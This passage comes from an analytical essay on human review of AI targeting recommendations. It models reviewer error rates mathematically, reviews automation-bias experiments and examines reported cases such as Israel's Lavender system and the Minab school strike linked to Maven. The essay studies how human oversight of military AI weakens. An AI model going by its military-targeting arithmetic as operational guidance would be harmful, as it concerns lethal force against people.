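A reviewer who rejects nominations at random avoids one wrong strike, but only because fewer strikes take place. The proportion of strikes that hit the wrong target stays at 10 per cent, as it does whenever *d* equals *r*. Refusals are therefore poor evidence of control, since a reviewer who rejects a tenth of all nominations may be picking out the wrong targets or rejecting at random.

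The hurried reviewer may also look better. He approves 96 of 100 nominations, compared with 87 or 88 for his careful colleague, and loses fewer than half as many valid targets. A commander who counts approvals and complaints about missed targets would probably promote him. His six additional wrong strikes come to light only if somebody investigates afterwards.

Even so, hurried review can be better than none. If a wrong strike is *w* times as bad as losing a valid target, review does more good than harm when 10*dw* > 90*r*, that is, when *w* > 9*r*/*d*. This threshold is about 0.56 for the careful reviewer and 0.9 for the hurried one, so anyone who thinks killing the wrong people is at least as bad as losing a valid target should prefer either reviewer to no review.

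This defence of authorisation assumes that the army would use the machine in the same way with or without a reviewer, but it might not. A commander who would accept only 50 unreviewed nominations risks five wrong strikes. If a hurried reviewer reassures her enough to accept all 100, she risks eight.

### How much time each review gets

Catching 80 per cent of the errors takes time. If *n* nominations arrive every hour, each review takes *t* minutes and *k* reviewers are on duty, each reviewer has *nt*/*k* minutes of work per hour. If 30 nominations arrive every hour and each takes ten minutes, five reviewers must work the full hour without a break. With any more work than that, they must let a queue build up or review faster.

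If the same five people get software that makes 300 nominations an hour, they have one minute to review each. Before, they faced three wrong nominations an hour and approved a fifth of them, which led to 0.6 wrong strikes an hour. Now they face 30 wrong nominations an hour, and if the one-minute limit turns them into hurried reviewers, they approve four-fifths of them, which leads to 24 wrong strikes. Ten times as many nominations then produce forty times as many wrong strikes, even though the machine is as accurate as before and a human still approves every strike.

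The army could avoid this by finding 45 more reviewers or by slowing the software down. Either way, it would lose part of what made the software attractive. But the ICRC points out that armed forces already recognise slowing down ("tactical patience") as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

### Reviewing the machine with its own evidence

More time helps the reviewer catch only the errors that the evidence on the screen can expose. Let *v* be the share of wrong nominations that this evidence can expose, and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches. The reviewer then catches a share *d* = *vc* of all wrong nominations, which cannot exceed *v* however long the reviewer looks.

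Suppose that two of the ten wrong nominations come from misread images, and the other eight from outdated records of what a building is for. The screen shows the image and the record, so a reviewer can spot a misread image but not an outdated record. A skilled reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the visible errors has a *d* of 0.18, and 8.2 wrong strikes go ahead, slightly more than with the hurried reviewer in the table. An extra hour per nomination could reduce this to eight at best. If a colleague instead supplies recent photographs that expose six of the eight outdated records, *v* rises to 0.8, and the same skill leaves 2.8 wrong strikes.

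The same limit applies to a chain of reviewers. If all ten errors were visible, three people who each independently catch half of the visible errors would let through an average of only 1.25 wrong strikes. If only two were visible, they would let through 8.25, because all three read the same outdated records and none could spot the other eight. A target approved by an analyst, a lawyer and a commander may therefore have had one check or three, depending on whether they got their facts from the same source.

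When a reviewer sees only the machine's evidence, *v* isn't always zero. People read some images better than software does, and an officer may know that farmers in this valley carry irrigation pipe on flatbed trucks. But if the reviewer has only a readout like the duty officer's, *d* falls towards *r*.

### From presenting information to recommending action

Whatever time and evidence they have, people may do worse simply because the machine has started to recommend actions. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation was of a higher degree if it covered a later stage of the task, in the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, or did more of the work within a stage. Most participants were students, and their tasks included finding faults in a simulated system and handling simulated air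 traffic.

Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
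| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved results while it worked but left people worse off when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. They found no degree of automation low enough to provide the benefits without the harm from failure.

The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In targeting, a display that classifies the truck does the first, and one that recommends striking it does the second. A human who authorises a recommended strike is therefore working with the second kind. Across the six experiments that made this comparison, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers advised keeping people involved in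 choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers made the comparison after seeing the overall results, and only two of the six experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1.00, seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

Those experiments also tested breakdowns, not wrong nominations. The automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand, whereas the duty officer faces software that is running normally but is wrong about the truck. The nearest measure of how people handle a wrong nomination is situation awareness, because the researchers counted commission and omission errors as signs of losing it. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

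Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, where the behaviour of the whole system is hard to foresee. A targeting headquarters is such a workplace. The experiments also predate current AI. In the newer tests with aircraft and drone images, people followed wrong recommendations, but the tests did not compare this with how people decide when they see the same information without a recommendation. The meta-analysis is a reason to expect that having a human authorise a machine's recommendations will weaken human checking, but the size of the effect in a real headquarters is unknown.

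### Lavender and the Gospel

Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described its use in the war in Gaza in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine in April 2024. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement, according to Progressive Hub. They told him that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes, for possible air strikes.

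Officers still approved the targets. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the marked person was male (Longreads, 2024). The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had chosen the target. Another source, whom Abraham calls B., spoke of "just a few seconds" (quoted in Common Dreams).

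The Israeli military gives a different account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirms that its intelligence officers use AI but says the output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software can be advisory, in that nothing happens without an officer's approval, even if the officer approves nearly everything. What the officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Checking that a target is male catches a woman marked by Lavender by mistake, but not a civilian man misclassified as a fighter. If one in ten wrong nominations is a woman, *d* is 0.1, and nine in ten wrong nominations go ahead whether the officer spends 20 seconds or 20 minutes on the check.

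The number of names does not explain the short reviews either. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,170 hours, which twenty officers could complete in under eight weeks. The army would have struck more slowly, and some of the intelligence would have gone out of date, but an army at war can find twenty officers. If Abraham's sources are right, the short reviews look more like a policy than a necessity.

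The error rate that commanders accepted may therefore explain more than the conduct of individual reviewers does. Abraham reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which the Inquirer's commentator found arguably more troubling than the 20 seconds. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. This is not an estimate of deaths, because marking a person was not the same as bombing them. A check that caught a tenth of the errors would have removed 370 wrong names. If commanders had accepted only the machine's higher-confidence nominations, and this had halved the error rate, even a list of the same length would have had 1,850 fewer wrong names.

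On this view, a human did make the decisive choice, as the Israeli military maintains, but made it before any individual name appeared on a screen. Longreads says the army gave "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists. An officer who then rejected every doubtful name would have been working against that policy. If this view is right, longer reviews would have fixed little unless commanders had also told reviewers to look for something else.

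The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other facilities as targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the system generates them "almost automatically", which a former intelligence officer compared to a factory. The reports of 20-second reviews concern Lavender and don't show that officers treated the Gospel's nominations the same way. Reviewers could in principle achieve a much higher *d* for buildings than for people, because a photograph may show that a building has become a clinic but can't show whether a man belongs to an armed group.

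Counting correct and incorrect nominations leaves out harm to bystanders. According to The Conversation, the +972 investigation also described a system called Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when people on Lavender's list return home, often to their families. A reviewer can correctly confirm that a man is a fighter, but the timing of the strike can still kill his children. Judging civilian harm is a separate decision from authorising the nomination, and a reviewer who has 20 seconds to authorise a nomination has not begun to judge the harm to civilians.

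### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the main targeting software of the US armed forces. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, describes it as combining more than 150 data inputs for commanders. It comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally taken part in the targeting process.

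Lyngaas describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer used Maven to identify possible targets and queue them for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously moved such detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Lyngaas's sources say AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, sifted data in the Iran war and flagged potential targets for commanders.

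The clearest documented effect is on speed. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking that they fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review of the Minab strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

That makes about 42 targets an hour. If staff had to review them at the same rate, one person working alone would have 86 seconds per target, and ten-minute reviews would occupy seven people around the clock. Reviewers may have had more time, because planners can review fixed sites days or weeks before a war begins. The number of strikes on the first day therefore does not show how long anybody spent on each target.

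Pentagon officials insist that people decide. Hegseth said so to the Senate, and an official quoted by Lyngaas said that operators and their commanders, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This establishes who is responsible for a strike, but not whether that person had the evidence to judge it. The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 also describes a larger future role for AI.

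### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the installation appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

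Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Hegseth announced a full investigation led by a general from outside the command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026).

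The Pentagon has not published the result of the investigation and says it is still going on. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, and in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold back the result until after the elections. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has at times blamed Iran. The account of the inquiry below therefore comes from officials who took part in it and spoke anonymously.

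These officials described several smaller failures. The military had identified the site as a Guard Corps facility years earlier and never corrected the entry. One analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. Cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. Such reviews were optional but had become routine, and the officials did not know whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

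A United Nations fact-finding mission went further in September, concluding in a non-binding report that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

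Counts of the dead differ. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, reports the count from the news outlet Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) gives the Iranian state broadcaster's figure.

| Where the figure appears | Whose figure it is | Killed in total | Children killed |
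|---|---|---|---|
| WBOI | Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 |
| Los Angeles Times | Bloomberg's investigation | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Hindustan Times | Account of the UN mission's findings | More than 150 | Not given separately |
| Livingstone | UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Press TV | Iranian state media | 168 | Not given separately |
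| Lyngaas | Iranian state media | Not given | At least 168 |
| ARY News | Report crediting the New York Times | 182 (168 students and 14 teachers) | 168 students |
| Fox News | Iranian authorities | 168 to 180 | Not given separately |

Reports give 168 as both the total death toll and the number of children killed. Teachers also died, so some reports have probably mistaken the total for the number of children. In March, Fox News quoted a journalist who said that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed the toll. Drop Site's later interviews give some independent support for a total above 150.

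### The part that the software played

While the investigation was under way, Lyngaas wrote that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role in the error. In the officials' later account, it played a limited role. Staff entered the site into Maven with its outdated classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some personnel at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why those personnel expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

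People had classified the school as a naval base before Maven received the record, and the software seems to have passed the mistake on, so none of this shows that AI misidentified the site. A list compiled by hand from the same database could have included the same school. The officials criticised the staff for what was in effect an omission error, in which people took the lack of a warning to mean that the record had been checked. It is unknown whether the staff would have looked more closely without Maven. They would have had hours instead of minutes for the list, but they would still have been under orders to strike on a huge scale.

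In the earlier arithmetic, Minab looks like a case of low *v*. Several people could approve the site, but each approval would add little if they all relied on the same entry. Commercial satellite images and the analyst's remarks from 2019 contradicted the entry. Someone who compared it with a recent image would have had a good chance of stopping the strike, even in a short review.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The staff's expectation that Maven would warn them about stale records is now partly justified. But the function can compare a record only with information it can access, and the analyst's remarks about Minab were in a system that the main database could not reach.

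## The machine offers options and a human selects

In selection from options, the human can choose among several proposals or reject them, whereas authorisation offers only one. Sharkey prefers selection, provided the human really deliberates. Whether people deliberate seems to depend a good deal on the kind of list they get.

### What a list omits and what it favours

Suppose the drone's software has found six vehicles that might be rocket launchers, and the commander has one missile available. An *unranked full list* shows her all six with facts about each, such as its distance from the depot and from the nearest house, and leaves the comparison to her. A *ranked short list* shows only the three highest-scoring vehicles, best first. A *list with one item highlighted* shows all six but marks one as the software's choice, perhaps with its box already ticked.

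Leaving options out affects a commander's choice differently from ranking them. If she distrusts the ranking, she can start reading at the bottom. But if the software shows only the top three vehicles, she can't consider the fourth unless it lets her open the full list. Even the full list contains only what the software found, so a launcher parked inside a barn won't appear on it.

A full list of options soon becomes useless when the human is choosing a plan rather than a single target. A planner can assign five missiles to three missions, one each, in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways, and ten missiles to ten missions in more than 3.6 million. Software has to filter these options, and whoever sets its criteria has already made part of the choice.

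Cummings and Bruni ran into this difficulty with their two missile displays. Military users found one too laborious and the other too short of detail. Cummings and colleagues expect designers of military software to keep struggling with this trade-off. The findings describe users' opinions of the displays, which may not reflect how well they matched missiles to missions with each one.

### Why choosing might be better than approving

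A person can approve a single proposal without considering an alternative. Given three proposals, the person has to choose, which means finding some difference between them. A commander comparing three proposed targets may notice that one truck is beside a farmhouse and another isn't.

A list can also leave value judgements to the human. Waiting forty minutes might spare the farmhouse but allow another salvo of rockets at the depot. Ranking "strike now" above "wait" builds in a judgement that preventing the salvo is worth the risk to the farmhouse. If the software shows both options and their expected consequences without ranking them, the commander can make that judgement herself.

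Comparison has a weakness in targeting, though, because it can show a commander which of three trucks is the most attractive target without showing whether she may lawfully attack any of them. The law of armed conflict requires her to know this about any truck she attacks. If all three are carrying irrigation pipe, she could compare them carefully and still strike the one whose pipe looks most like a rocket.

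A list of targets may not include a "strike none" option, which would make it easier for the commander to refuse them all. She can always do so in principle, but if the screen offers three trucks and no way to decline, she has to close the program or telephone someone. An option worded "none of these" could prompt the software to find three more trucks, while "strike none" ends the search.

Careful selection also takes longer than careful authorisation. If checking one nomination properly takes ten minutes, as assumed earlier, checking three takes half an hour. It seems reasonable for a commander who has only ten minutes to glance at all three and then spend most of her time on her favourite. But the glance then determines which truck gets the proper check, and the software's ranking may influence her most at that stage.

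### Four kinds of help in a simulated battle

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared several kinds of list in an experiment published in 2007. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes it. Participants had to use a map of enemy units, friendly units and a friendly headquarters to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to fight it. Software helped them in one of four ways, and its advice was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

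| What the software showed | Accuracy when the software was right | Accuracy when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as distances but no ranking | Smallest gain | No comparable fall |
| All possible pairings, in order of priority | Larger gain | Drastic fall |
| The top three pairings | Larger again | Drastic fall |
| The best pairing only | Largest gain | Drastic fall |

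The ranked forms also sped up decisions significantly when they were right. The falls in accuracy were larger with the software that was right 80 per cent of the time than with the 60 per cent version. Parasuraman and his co-authors attribute this to people relying too much on software that is seldom wrong.

The prioritised list of all pairings is the most informative case. Participants could have found the right pairing further down, but their accuracy fell drastically when the order was wrong, so omission can't explain the harm in that condition. The ranking may not explain all of it either, because Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also credit the unranked list with keeping the raw data in view. Some participants may have made mistakes because they had no distances to compare. An unranked list can also mislead in fewer ways, since it puts no pairing first.

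An older experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) supports the same conclusion. Participants in an air-defence task received either information about a target's status or a recommendation about its identity. When the help was imperfect, recommendations harmed performance more than status information did.

From these results, Parasuraman and his co-authors recommend that in high-risk settings software should automate decisions only to a moderate level, leaving room for the operator's input. The experiment supports limiting automation better than it supports a moderate level, because the top-three list was the medium level of decision automation and failed in much the same way as the single recommendation. If the main concern is wrong advice, the evidence favours not ranking the options at all.

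### How much a wrong recommendation costs

A later experiment with the same kind of task allows an estimate of the size of the effect for a single recommendation. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues looked for a genetic reason why some people follow wrong advice more than others. They selected 100 adults aged 18 to 28, half with each of two genetic profiles.

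The map showed three enemy units and six artillery units that could engage them, which makes 18 possible pairings. Under the rules, an enemy had to be within 20 kilometres of the artillery, the closest pair had priority, and distance to the headquarters settled ties. Participants had ten seconds to decide. They first did 50 trials without help, then 50 with recommendations that were always right, and then 200 with recommendations that were right 80 per cent of the time.

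| Condition | Correct decisions, first genetic group | Correct decisions, second genetic group |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Recommendations always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Recommendations right 80% of the time | 89.9% | 87.6% |

The figures in the last row combine trials with right and wrong advice. Suppose that participants did as well with right advice in the last condition as they had when all the advice was right, with an average of 93.8 per cent. Writing *x* for their accuracy with wrong advice,

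0.8 × 93.8 + 0.2 × *x* = 88.75, so *x* ≈ 69 per cent.

This is a rough estimate. If their accuracy with correct advice were 92 or 95 per cent, *x* would be about 76 or 64 per cent. All these values are below the 83 per cent that participants achieved without help.

Overall, the recommendations still improved accuracy, because four out of five were right. On the same estimate, the benefit would disappear if the software were right less than about 58 per cent of the time. The real threshold is probably lower, since people appear to rely less on software that is often wrong. So a commander who counts every error equally has a reason to accept ranking, despite the drastic falls in the earlier experiment. Her reason is weaker if the errors the software causes are worse than those it prevents.

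Participants could check a recommendation by clicking a button that displayed the distances between the recommended units and the headquarters, but not the distances for the other 17 pairings. They could learn that the proposed artillery unit was 12 kilometres from its target, but they had to go back to the map to find out whether another was closer. The genetic group that checked more often was also more accurate when the advice was wrong, although this doesn't prove that checking was the reason.

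Both experiments show how a ranking can affect a choice between targets, but they leave out much of what makes targeting difficult. The map already marked enemy units as enemies, so a wrong answer could result in a poor pairing but not an attack on a school. Participants also had to choose a pairing every time, so the experiments did not test whether people would decline to strike.

### Airline pilots and a route between two storms

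Pilots who re-plan a flight around bad weather face a choice with more at stake and no explicit rule for the right answer. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave four such problems to 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used one of three designs:

- In the *sketching* design, the pilot drew a route point by point, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
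- In the *constraints* design, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the *automatic* design, the computer proposed a route at the outset, with limits of no turbulence and no rain. The pilot could still change the limits or sketch another route.

The first problem was a flight from Portland to the Chicago area with a line of thunderstorms in the way. All 30 pilots chose reasonable routes north of the storms. Most of those who had a computer-generated route took it, while six of the ten who sketched their own stayed further from the storms. Drawing the route leg by leg had made the sketchers look closely at the point where it turned back past the thunderstorms, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

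The third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to make the computer suggest a poor route. The computer treated the forecast as certain. If asked for no turbulence and no rain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A western route was better. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten.

| Design | First problem: took the computer's route | First problem: worked out more than one route | Third problem: took the poor eastern route | Third problem: worked out routes in more than one direction |
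|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Constraints | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic | 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The last two columns cast doubt on the idea that comparing options protects people from a bad one. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic design worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either other group, but four of the ten still took the poor route. Layton and colleagues found that several pilots generated the western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end. With no other alternative in mind, they fell back on the computer's first suggestion without considering what the storms on either side of it might do. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

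With ten pilots per design, the difference between one and four poor choices is weak evidence. If the designs had made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten. The pilots' comments while they worked are better evidence for the mechanism than the counts are for the size of the effect.

Some sketchers, who worked without the computer's suggestions, also chose poorly. In the second problem, four of the ten went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer, and three sketchers never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 19 went north. In the third problem, one sketcher flew all the way round the eastern side of the weather and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. Another chose the poor eastern route without any prompting. Keeping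 people busy with the details therefore doesn't guarantee a good choice, and Layton and colleagues reject it as a general rule.

In the fourth problem, the pilots disagreed about how to avoid a storm, and no computer could have settled the disagreement. Going north saved about 2 per cent of the fuel and three minutes, while going south kept further from weather that was moving north-east. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues conclude that people should be able to build their own alternatives, because pilots differ in their preferences and there was no objective way to say who was right.

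They also proposed something close to selection from options. The computer would find the best route of each kind, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and the pilot would choose. They speculated that this might lead pilots to look at the important data and judge each route as a whole, but their experiment didn't test the idea. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that an offered route was poor.

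Their proposal does suggest a better short list for the commander. The three highest-scoring plans could easily be three ways of hitting the same truck in the next five minutes. A list of the best plan of each kind might include striking now, waiting for the open road, sending a patrol to look, and leaving the truck alone. The software would still determine which plans count as different kinds, but the commander would at least see that waiting was possible.

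### When a ranked list becomes a recommendation

Suppose that the best available option appears in a machine's top-three list 95 times in 100, and is first on the list 80 times. An officer who always takes the first item will choose the best option 80 times. The second and third items have no effect on this officer's choices, so in practice the officer is only authorising the machine's first option.

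An officer who looks at all three options and recognises the best one in a share *q* of the lists that contain it will choose correctly 95*q* times. That exceeds the 80 correct choices of an officer who always takes the first option only if *q* is above 0.84. An officer who considers all three but recognises the best only three times in four gets 71 right. Offering options therefore improves results only if the human can tell them apart well enough, which becomes harder as the ranking improves.

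How often officers choose the first option is therefore a poor measure of deliberation, just as the number of refusals is a poor measure of control under authorisation.

To test whether the ranking sways its officers, an army could run an exercise in which two groups of officers see the same three trucks, with truck B first on one group's list and third on the other's. If 70 per cent choose truck B when it is listed first and only 40 per cent when it is listed third, the order has changed the decisions of about 30 officers in every 100. If the two rates are the same, officers are probably judging the trucks on their merits, or at least on something other than their place on the list.

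A second test would put a wrong target first and count how many officers choose it. The simulated battle was in effect such a test, and it showed that even the list of all possible pairings worked as a recommendation. Officers in a real headquarters may be better trained and have more than ten seconds to decide. But their colleagues and superiors can see which item the software put first, and an officer who picks the third may have to explain why.

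### Sets that contain the truth 95 times in 100

To help an officer identify an object, the software can show a *prediction set*, which has enough labels to include the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. If α is 0.05, the set contains the true label at least 95 per cent of the time, a percentage called its *coverage*. An ordinary top-three list doesn't show how often the true label is missing from it. A clear image may need only the label "launcher", while a blurred one may need "launcher", "pipe" and "crane", so the officer can also judge how uncertain the software is from the size of the set.

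The usual way of building such sets is called conformal prediction. In a simple version it has four steps:

1. Collect *n* images that the software has not trained on and whose true labels people have established.
2. Give each image a score, equal to 1 minus the confidence that the software assigned to the true label. A high score means that the software did badly.
3. Put the scores in order from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
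4. For a new image, calculate the same kind of score for every possible label, and include each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 images and α at 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. Suppose it is 0.80. The set then includes every label to which the software gives at least 20 per cent confidence. If the software gives a truck 55 per cent for "launcher", 30 for "pipe" and 10 for "crane", the officer sees "launcher" and "pipe". The truck that the duty officer approved at 91 per cent would have only one label in its set.

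The method works because the new image's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the order, provided the image comes from the same conditions as the other 99. The score therefore has a 95 per cent chance of falling in the first 95, and when it does, the true label is in the set. This holds even if the software is inaccurate, though poor software produces larger sets. The 95 per cent no longer holds if conditions change, as when the enemy brings in new decoys.

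Coverage limits what the human can achieve. If the officer must choose a label from the set, the choice can be right only when the set contains the truth:

accuracy = coverage × the officer's accuracy when the truth is in the set.

If the machine's options include the correct one 95 per cent of the time (a coverage of 0.95), and the officer then picks it 90 per cent of the time, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Even a perfect officer can't exceed 0.95. This arrangement improves the accuracy of an officer who would be right 80 per cent of the time alone. An officer who would be right 88 per cent of the time alone does worse with it, unless having the options raises their accuracy to about 93 per cent when the correct one is included.

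Higher coverage raises the maximum possible accuracy, but it also makes the sets larger and the choice harder. If going from 95 to 99 per cent coverage adds so many labels that the officer's accuracy within the set drops from 90 to 84 per cent, overall accuracy falls from 0.855 to about 0.83. The best coverage depends on how people choose from sets of different sizes. An army would have to measure this with its own officers, because their accuracy without help doesn't reliably predict how well they choose from a set. The pilots with a computer-generated route, for example, looked at the weather differently from those who drew their own.

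Allowing the officer to choose a label outside the set removes the ceiling on accuracy. If the set omits the correct label in 5 per cent of cases and the officer finds it in 40 per cent of those, overall accuracy rises by 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. But the officer will sometimes leave the set when it contains the correct label. If this lowers accuracy on covered cases from 90 to 87 per cent, the total is about 0.847, slightly worse than with a forced choice. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but a commander might accept a slightly lower total if officers who leave the set mostly do so because they have recognised an ambulance.

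Coverage is an average over all cases, so it can also hide failures on rare types of vehicle. If 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, the sets could omit the label "ambulance" all 20 times and still cover 98 per cent of vehicles. The remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each type of vehicle from images of that type. For 95 per cent coverage, this takes at least 19 images of ambulances, and with fewer the software has to include "ambulance" in every set.

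A cautious commander might decide to strike only when every label in the set is a military objective. If the set contained "launcher" and "pipe", she would wait or send a patrol. The rule is sensible, but 95 per cent coverage doesn't mean that 95 per cent of her strikes would hit a launcher. Out of 1,000 vehicles, about 50 will have sets that lack the true label. If 100 sets contain only "launcher", all 50 faulty sets could be among them, and half of her strikes would then hit something else. To learn how often these launcher-only sets are wrong, she would need someone to check a sample of them against what was on the ground.

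## The machine acts unless a human stops it, or within limits set beforehand

Under supervision with veto, the strike goes ahead if the person does nothing, whereas under authorisation or selection from options it does not. Under delegation within limits, a human decides before the launch, and there may be nobody watching when the weapon finds something to attack.

These two arrangements require different judgments from the human, though people often merge them because both let a weapon fire without an order for that particular shot. A supervisor has to judge one target within seconds, while a commander who sets limits usually has more time but has to judge in advance everything the weapon might meet. The Pentagon's 2026 phrase about AI that initiates actions "with human monitoring" could cover either arrangement.

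### A ship and a loitering munition

Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, has a setting called Auto-Special, which Kahn and colleagues describe in their 2024 brief. When this setting is on, the ship fires at any threat that meets set parameters unless a sailor halts the engagement. An officer who recognises an incoming "missile" as a friendly fighter has to intervene to stop the ship firing at it. Someone chose the parameters, so the ship's defence also involves some delegation, but the crew can still catch mistaken targets that meet them.

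Suppose the commander from the earlier strike sends a loitering munition to look for rocket launchers. She confines it to an area ten kilometres square, gives it forty minutes, and has it ditch in a reservoir if it finds nothing. If the radio link fails after launch, nobody can stop the munition from attacking the vehicle it picks. The result then depends on how well she chose the limits and how well the software recognises launchers.

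*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how the US military has limited weapons that search for and attack targets on their own. Their software lets them attack only objects that match a library of approved targets, and planners restrict the area and duration of the search. One such weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because defence leaders thought the risk of a wrong attack was still too high, especially if the search area or duration grew.

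A smaller search area lowers the risk of a wrong attack when it contains fewer civilian vehicles. In a hypothetical example, if the weapon inspects eight civilian trucks and has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking each for a launcher, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. Halving the area, and with it the number of trucks, reduces the chance to about 8 per cent without any improvement in the software.

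The setting can matter more than the size of the area. Work's example is CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo by itself. It could wait far longer than forty minutes, but there was nothing civilian underwater for it to hit, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

### Whether a veto can arrive in time

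A veto works only if the supervisor can notice the problem, understand it and act before the weapon does. If these steps take *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ seconds and the veto window is *W* seconds, then

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ < *W*.

Suppose a frigate's radar picks up an object 20 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second, a speed consistent with a cruise missile or a fighter. The ship has to launch its interceptor by the time the object is 10 kilometres away, which leaves 40 seconds. The software takes 10 seconds to establish a track and label it hostile, so the officer has 30 seconds.

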